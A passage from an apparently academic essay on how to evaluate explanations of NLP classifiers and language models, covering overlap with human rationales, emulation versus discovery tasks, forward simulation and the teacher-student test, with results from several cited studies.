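The proposal to supply arguments on several sides also needs testing, even where faithfulness isn't at issue. In the experiment by Palta and colleagues, people who read arguments both for and against an answer separated correct from wrong answers less well than people who read neither. The gap was 0.97 points for the social questions and 1.46 for the general ones. The questions were easy and people's first impressions were usually right, so the arguments had more room to worsen their judgments than to improve them. A doctor facing an unclear case might benefit from reading arguments on several sides. Researchers would have to test this by comparing her diagnoses with and without the model's arguments,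 because they couldn't learn it from her opinion of the arguments.

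## When is agreement with people the right test of an explanation?

Agreement with people is a reasonable test of an explanation when people decide what the right answer is and the user wants reasons a person would accept. It is a poor test when the right answer depends on something the text doesn't show, or when the user needs to know what the model will do next.

Indira Sen and colleagues criticized human rationales at a 2021 workshop on NLP and human-computer interaction. One of their complaints is that it's unclear what high or low overlap with them implies for the aims Lipton listed, such as trust, transferability and fair decisions. They don't discuss each aim separately, but overlap is relevant to them in quite different ways.

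### Overlap and Lipton's aims

Overlap is relevant to *trust*, meaning feeling at ease with a model, because people tend to be comfortable with reasons they would have given themselves. In the experiments in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022), participants were more likely to agree with a prediction when its explanation fitted their intuitions. This calls for caution, because an explanation can fit someone's intuitions even when the prediction is wrong. For trust in Lipton's sense of willingness to hand over control, researchers can compare the model's mistakes with people's directly, without any highlights.

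Overlap with human rationales is most justified as a test when the goal is *transferability*. "Horrendous" will still signal a negative review next year and on another website, so a model that relies on it should keep working, while a model that relies on question marks may not. But this assumes that the highlighted words are the ones the model relies on, and overlap barely rose when BERT improved in the planted-punctuation test. Testing the model on reviews from the other website is more direct.

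When the goal is *causality*, a good explanation can score badly on overlap with human rationales. Annotators mark what they already believe is relevant, so an explanation that pointed to a cause they didn't suspect would have little overlap with their rationales.

Agreement with people can also be a poor test of *informativeness*, because a doctor learns little from a highlight that marks exactly what she would have marked. The highlight may still save her time, though. If she is reading a 5,000-word report of a medical trial, it can take her straight to the main result, and overlap with a specialist's marks is a fair measure of how well it does that.

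When the goal is *fair and ethical decisions*, high overlap with human rationales can hide bias. If annotators tend to mark dialect words as signs of hostility, a classifier with the same bias will match their rationales well. A better test for bias is to rewrite the same comment in different dialects and compare the classifier's labels.

### Emulation and discovery

Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, distinguish *emulation* tasks from *discovery* tasks. In an emulation task, people define the right answer and the model learns to imitate them. In a discovery task, the label comes from events in the world, such as whether a defendant committed a crime while on bail, and a model may use patterns that people miss. Tan applies the distinction to human explanations and observes that most datasets of these explanations assume an emulation task.

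Review sentiment is an emulation task. If nearly every competent reader calls a review negative, no further fact could show them to be wrong. Readers also know what makes it negative. If a model's highlight leaves out "extraordinarily horrendous" and marks the director's name, they can rightly object that the name is a bad reason for the label, even though the highlight may describe the model accurately.

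The popularity of a message is different. In *The Effect of Wording on Message Propagation*, Tan, Lee and Pang (2014) studied pairs of tweets in which the same person posted the same link in different words, and asked which version got more retweets. The pairing controlled for the author's fame and the topic. In an example that Tan sent to a linguistics mailing list, one tweet about food trucks ended "Let's help support them!" The other called the trucks "the epitome of small independently owned LOCAL businesses" and asked people to sign a petition.

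An annotator can mark persuasive words in either tweet, but the label depends on what thousands of other people did. Suppose she marks "LOCAL" and the model's highlight marks "Sign the petition". This disagreement isn't evidence against the model, and agreement would only show that the highlight matched her theory of what makes people retweet. A better test would be to post new pairs of messages that differ only in the highlighted phrase and compare their retweets.

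The same text can belong to both kinds of task. Lai and colleagues used 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels, half from TripAdvisor and half written by crowdworkers who imagined a stay. One of the invented reviews begins "You made Chicago a wonderful stay! The room was gorgeous!" Anyone judging its sentiment would mark "wonderful" and "gorgeous", but a simple linear model classifying it as genuine or invented gave weight to "Chicago", "my" and "will".

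"Chicago" is a useful clue that a hotel review is invented, because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of particular places, but few annotators would think of marking it. Scoring the model's explanations against their marks would penalize it for using one of its better clues. The linear model detected invented reviews with 86% accuracy, while people reached only about 60%, even after a tutorial on the patterns.

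Still, we shouldn't believe every surprising highlight. According to *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, people doing discovery tasks find it hard to tell whether a counterintuitive pattern is valid or spurious. The word "Chicago" would presumably be useless for hotels in Boston, although the habit behind it might carry over.

Chen and colleagues describe this difficulty formally. Let $f(x)$ be the correct label for a text $x$ and $g(x)$ the model's prediction. The model's errors are then

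$$z(x) = \mathbb{1}[f(x) \neq g(x)],$$

which is 1 when the prediction is wrong and 0 when it is right. Explanations mostly come from $g$, so they can teach someone about $g$. Chen and colleagues prove that explanations can't improve her understanding of $f$ or $z$ without some assumption about her intuitions for the task. In the hotel example, she needs to realize that people who never visited a hotel lack details to report. Discovery tasks therefore still need human judgement to connect a pattern with the world, but marks that annotators made beforehand don't supply it.

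Lai and colleagues describe emulation and discovery as two ends of a continuum, because a model that emulates experts may lead novices to discoveries. If a model imitates dermatologists, its explanations may closely match their reasons and still surprise patients. So even when people define the right answer, researchers have to choose whose reasons to compare the model's explanations with.

### A contested label

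It is harder to say whether agreement with people is the right test for sexism detection. People supply the labels, and no outside measure, such as a retweet count, can settle a dispute, but people also disagree about what sexism is.

Sen and colleagues consider "women" and "terrible drivers" a sound rationale for labeling "women are terrible drivers" sexist, because together the words express a stereotype. "Terrible" alone conveys the insult but not the generalization about women. Measuring overlap with the human rationale is somewhat useful here, because a highlight containing only "terrible" would score badly, which might lead a developer to investigate. She could change "women" to "tourists" and check whether the classifier still labels the sentence sexist. If it does, it is probably responding to the insult.

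Low overlap is less informative when annotators disagree with each other. A sexism classifier with low overlap may rely on the wrong words, or it may have learned from people who view sexism differently from the annotators who marked the test set. It would make little sense to require the same overlap from a moral values classifier as from a sentiment classifier. Sen and colleagues expect lower overlap for moral values because they are more subjective and harder to attach to particular words.

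They also warn that researchers often remove texts with low agreement from training data, although these texts may be needed to fully understand the concept. Removing them from the test data as well will make overlap look better than it should for the comments that moderators find most difficult.

It would help to compare a model's highlights only with the marks of people who chose the same label, and to report the results separately for different groups of annotators. An organization with a written policy on sexism can run a more definite test by asking trained staff to mark the words that break the policy and checking whether the model's highlights match. A good match would show that the highlights are acceptable reasons under that policy. This is a narrower claim than saying they are the reasons people in general would give, and it is much easier to check.

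### Different users, different tests

Sen and colleagues consider what annotators, developers and two sorts of users need. They call the users decision makers, such as moderators and recruiters, and *sense makers*, such as social scientists who look for patterns in text. The paper doesn't assign a test to each, but their needs suggest some:

| Person | Question | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Why do we disagree about this label? | Whether annotators settle more disputes after seeing each other's rationales |
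| Developer | What leads the model to make mistakes? | Changing the suspected words; forward simulation |
| Decision maker | Should I accept this prediction? | Accuracy of her decisions with and without the explanation |
| Researcher | Does this pattern exist outside the model? | Controlled statistical tests and experiments |

Sen and colleagues suggest that annotators use rationales to explain themselves to one another and resolve disputes, which doesn't require a model. Developers can learn from those disputes before they train one. If half the annotators mark "women" in the sentence about drivers and the others see only a rude remark, the definition of sexism probably needs work. Developers can also use the disagreement to estimate roughly how predictable the label can be.

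Sen and colleagues are more favourable to overlap for decision makers. They suggest that moderators might want to know how well a model reproduces human decision-making based on evidence, and that a score giving more weight to important words could measure this. Such a score would detect when a highlight leaves out "not", but a moderator also has to decide when to overrule the model, and a convincing highlight may make her less likely to do so. Overlap suits her better when she has to tell a user why a comment broke the rules, because she needs a reason the user can understand and dispute.

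Boyd-Graber, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of Explanations*, recommend testing explanations on the user's actual goal. They cite evidence that simplified tasks, such as guessing a model's output, poorly predict success in real use. The hotel reviews show why the actual goal matters. With help from the model while they worked, people detected invented reviews more than 70% of the time, which was an improvement for them but still well below what the model achieved alone.

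Sen and colleagues argue that neither overlap nor forward simulation suits researchers looking for unknown patterns. They are right about overlap but a little too quick to dismiss forward simulation. A historian who can predict a model's output has learned something about the pattern it found, though she still has to test whether the pattern is genuine.

*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, Marini et al., 2026) gives an example from speeches in the US Congress. Earlier methods had found that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" predicts a Republican speaker with high accuracy. But the phrase is confounded with which party holds the majority, and its effect reverses in different sessions. Asking a historian how plausible the phrase sounded would not have revealed this.

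Their own system uses one language model to propose patterns and another to test them while controlling for other factors. For example, if longer counterarguments seem more persuasive in online debates, the system can test whether length still matters after accounting for citations, which longer arguments may also contain more of. When data scientists checked the system's findings, fewer than 5% were false, compared with 20% to 25% for earlier methods. Sengupta and colleagues then ran a live experiment with a consumer brand to test the system's hypotheses about what makes people sign up on a form, and report an effect of +344%. None of these tests required anyone to mark the right words in advance.

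Sen and colleagues leave for future work the people a system makes decisions about. Chen and colleagues include them and point out that their needs differ. A patient mostly wants the correct diagnosis, while a defendant or loan applicant may care more about how the model decides and whether it made a mistake, because she may want to appeal.

### Forward simulation

In *forward simulation*, a person or another model tries to predict a model's outputs, with and without an explanation. If the explanation improves the predictions, it has conveyed something useful. Many papers call this simulatability, but Lipton uses that term for models whose calculations a person can work through. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the model's output, even when that output is wrong, so in Chen and colleagues' terms the test measures understanding of the model ($g$) rather than the task ($f$).

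Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used GPT-5-mini to predict the answers of three smaller language models. The procedure was:

1. A model answers a question about a Wikipedia passage.
2. GPT-5-mini receives the question, the model's answer and a second question about the same passage. It predicts how the model will answer the second question.
3. GPT-5-mini predicts again, this time with an explanation of the model's *first* answer.
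4. The researchers subtract the share of exactly correct predictions in step 2 from the share in step 3.

They did this for 1,204 pairs of questions, some of which the passage didn't answer. The gains differed greatly between types of explanation:

| Explanation of the first answer | Gain for the three models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The most important word, according to an attribution method | −1.1 to 0.6 |
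| The most important sentence, quoted | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The selected evidence, reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| A reason the model wrote after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning the model wrote before its answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

Rewording the evidence made it more fluent but much less useful than quoting it directly. The choice of sentence also mattered. For Llama, one of the three models, the selected sentence gave a gain of 16.9 points, while random sentences gave an average gain of 4.5.

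However, the prompts Hong and Roth print don't include the passage. GPT-5-mini had to predict the model's answers about a text it couldn't see, so a sentence quoted from the passage might help simply by supplying a fact. In one case, the second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and GPT-5-mini first predicted 1890. After seeing the model's reasoning, which mentioned that the passage described an Office of *Western* Medicine and no Eastern one, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. It could have made this correction from that fact about the passage alone, without learning anything about the model.

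Hong and Roth tested how specific a model's reasoning is to that model by using it to predict another model's answers. Qwen's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's answers by 22.8 points, nearly as much as Llama's own reasoning did (24.0). They accept that most of the gain comes from information about the task and that a smaller part is specific to the model. Giving the predictor the passage in both rounds would be a simple way to reduce the part that comes from task information.

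The result also depends on which model makes the predictions. When Hong and Roth replaced GPT-5-mini with DeepSeek-R1, the gain from quoted sentences for Llama fell from 16.9 points to 3.9. The gain from step-by-step reasoning was still 17.9 points.

Even when people can see the passage, a false explanation can help them predict the classifier's output. If the explanations for the classifier that relied on exclamation marks cited words of praise such as "moving and funny", people would expect it to label other enthusiastic reviews positive. They would usually be right, because enthusiastic reviewers use a lot of exclamation marks. They would be wrong about "What a waste of two hours!", but the test would reveal this only if the researchers had included such a review. The test therefore needs cases in which the stated reason and a likely shortcut lead to different predictions.

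### The teacher and student test

Explanations can also give away the answer. Trojan explanations, for example, encode a label in the position of the highlighted words, so anyone who noticed the code could score perfectly in forward simulation.

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, avoid this by withholding explanations at test time. Lipton is a co-author, and the test is the sort of stated objective he had asked for. Pruthi and colleagues compare it to an applicant studying a university's past admission decisions to predict new ones. If the committee had given reasons for its past decisions, she should be able to predict better, even though new applications come without reasons. A reason such as "We received far too many applications" wouldn't help her predict who gets in.

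The *teacher* in the test is the model to be explained, and the *student* is usually another model. One student learns from texts and the teacher's labels. Another learns from the same texts and labels together with the teacher's highlights, either through attention supervision or by learning to predict the highlighted words as a second task. Both then label new texts without highlights. Their score is the rate at which they agree with the teacher:

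$$A(f_S, f_T) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathbb{1}\{f_S(x) = f_T(x)\}\right],$$

where $f_S(x)$ is the student's label for a text and $f_T(x)$ is the teacher's. The value of the highlights is the difference between the two students' scores. The correct labels play no part.

Pruthi and colleagues first tried the method with a human teacher, using the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had collected. With 600 reviews, the annotator's highlights raised the student's score from 75.5% to 81.5%. The score fell as the researchers removed more of the highlights at random.

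They then used BERT as the teacher. It labelled film reviews with 93.5% accuracy, and each explanation method highlighted 10% of the words in a review. These are the scores of a BERT student that learned from 1,000 reviews through attention supervision:

| Highlighted words | Agreement with the teacher |
|---|---|
| None | 91.5% |
| Random | 90.6% |
| The first words if positive, the next ones if negative | 82.8% |
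| LIME | 91.3% |
| Integrated Gradients | 92.6% |
| Attention | 93.9% |

The trick of encoding the label in the position of the highlight failed badly. LIME didn't help either, although it had the best sufficiency and comprehensiveness of any method for this teacher. Pruthi and colleagues attribute those scores to the fact that LIME learns from texts with words removed, which resemble the texts used in the deletion tests. Random words didn't help this student, though they did in many of Herrewijnen and colleagues' experiments, so the gain from attention probably depended on which words it selected.

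Attention highlights also helped a student that had no attention layer and instead learned to predict the highlighted words. With 4,000 reviews, they raised that student's score from 71.1% to 78.1%. This suggests that attention's good results don't come only from an unfair advantage with students that learn through attention.

However, highlights that merely encoded the label raised the same student's score almost as much, to 77.4%. With 8,000 reviews, these highlights added only 0.6 points. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that such highlights don't beat the student without explanations, which is true of most of their comparisons but not of the one that reached 77.4%. Perhaps any second task makes it easier to train a small network on limited data. In any case, researchers should try several students and include meaningless highlights as a control, as this study did.

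Withholding explanations also doesn't ensure that they are true. Since the teacher was right 93.5% of the time, anything that teaches a student about sentiment will also help it imitate the teacher. An annotator who had never seen the teacher could probably provide useful highlights, just as Zaidan and colleagues' annotator helped a student learn human labels. A higher score therefore doesn't show that the teacher relied on the highlighted words. The evidence would be stronger if the student also learned to reproduce the teacher's mistakes.

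Pruthi and colleagues took this precaution when they tried the test with people. Thirty crowdworkers, in three groups, each saw 40 film reviews with the teacher's labels and highlights, then predicted its labels for 20 more reviews without highlights. The teacher had mislabelled half of the reviews, so workers couldn't do well just by judging the sentiment. They predicted the teacher's label correctly 68% of the time after seeing LIME's highlights, 69% after seeing highlights based on attention and 75% after seeing random words highlighted. The groups were small and the differences weren't statistically significant, but the results provide no evidence that the highlights that helped machine students also helped people.

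Hong and Roth ran a version of the teacher and student test on their question-answering models. Training on step-by-step reasoning improved a student's predictions of Llama's answers by 15.3 points, but its predictions of Mistral's by only 3.3. Training on quoted sentences changed the results by between −1.0 and 0.2 points. These students could read the passage when they made their predictions, so they didn't need an explanation to supply facts from it. That may be why the quoted sentences, which had helped GPT-5-mini so much, barely helped them.
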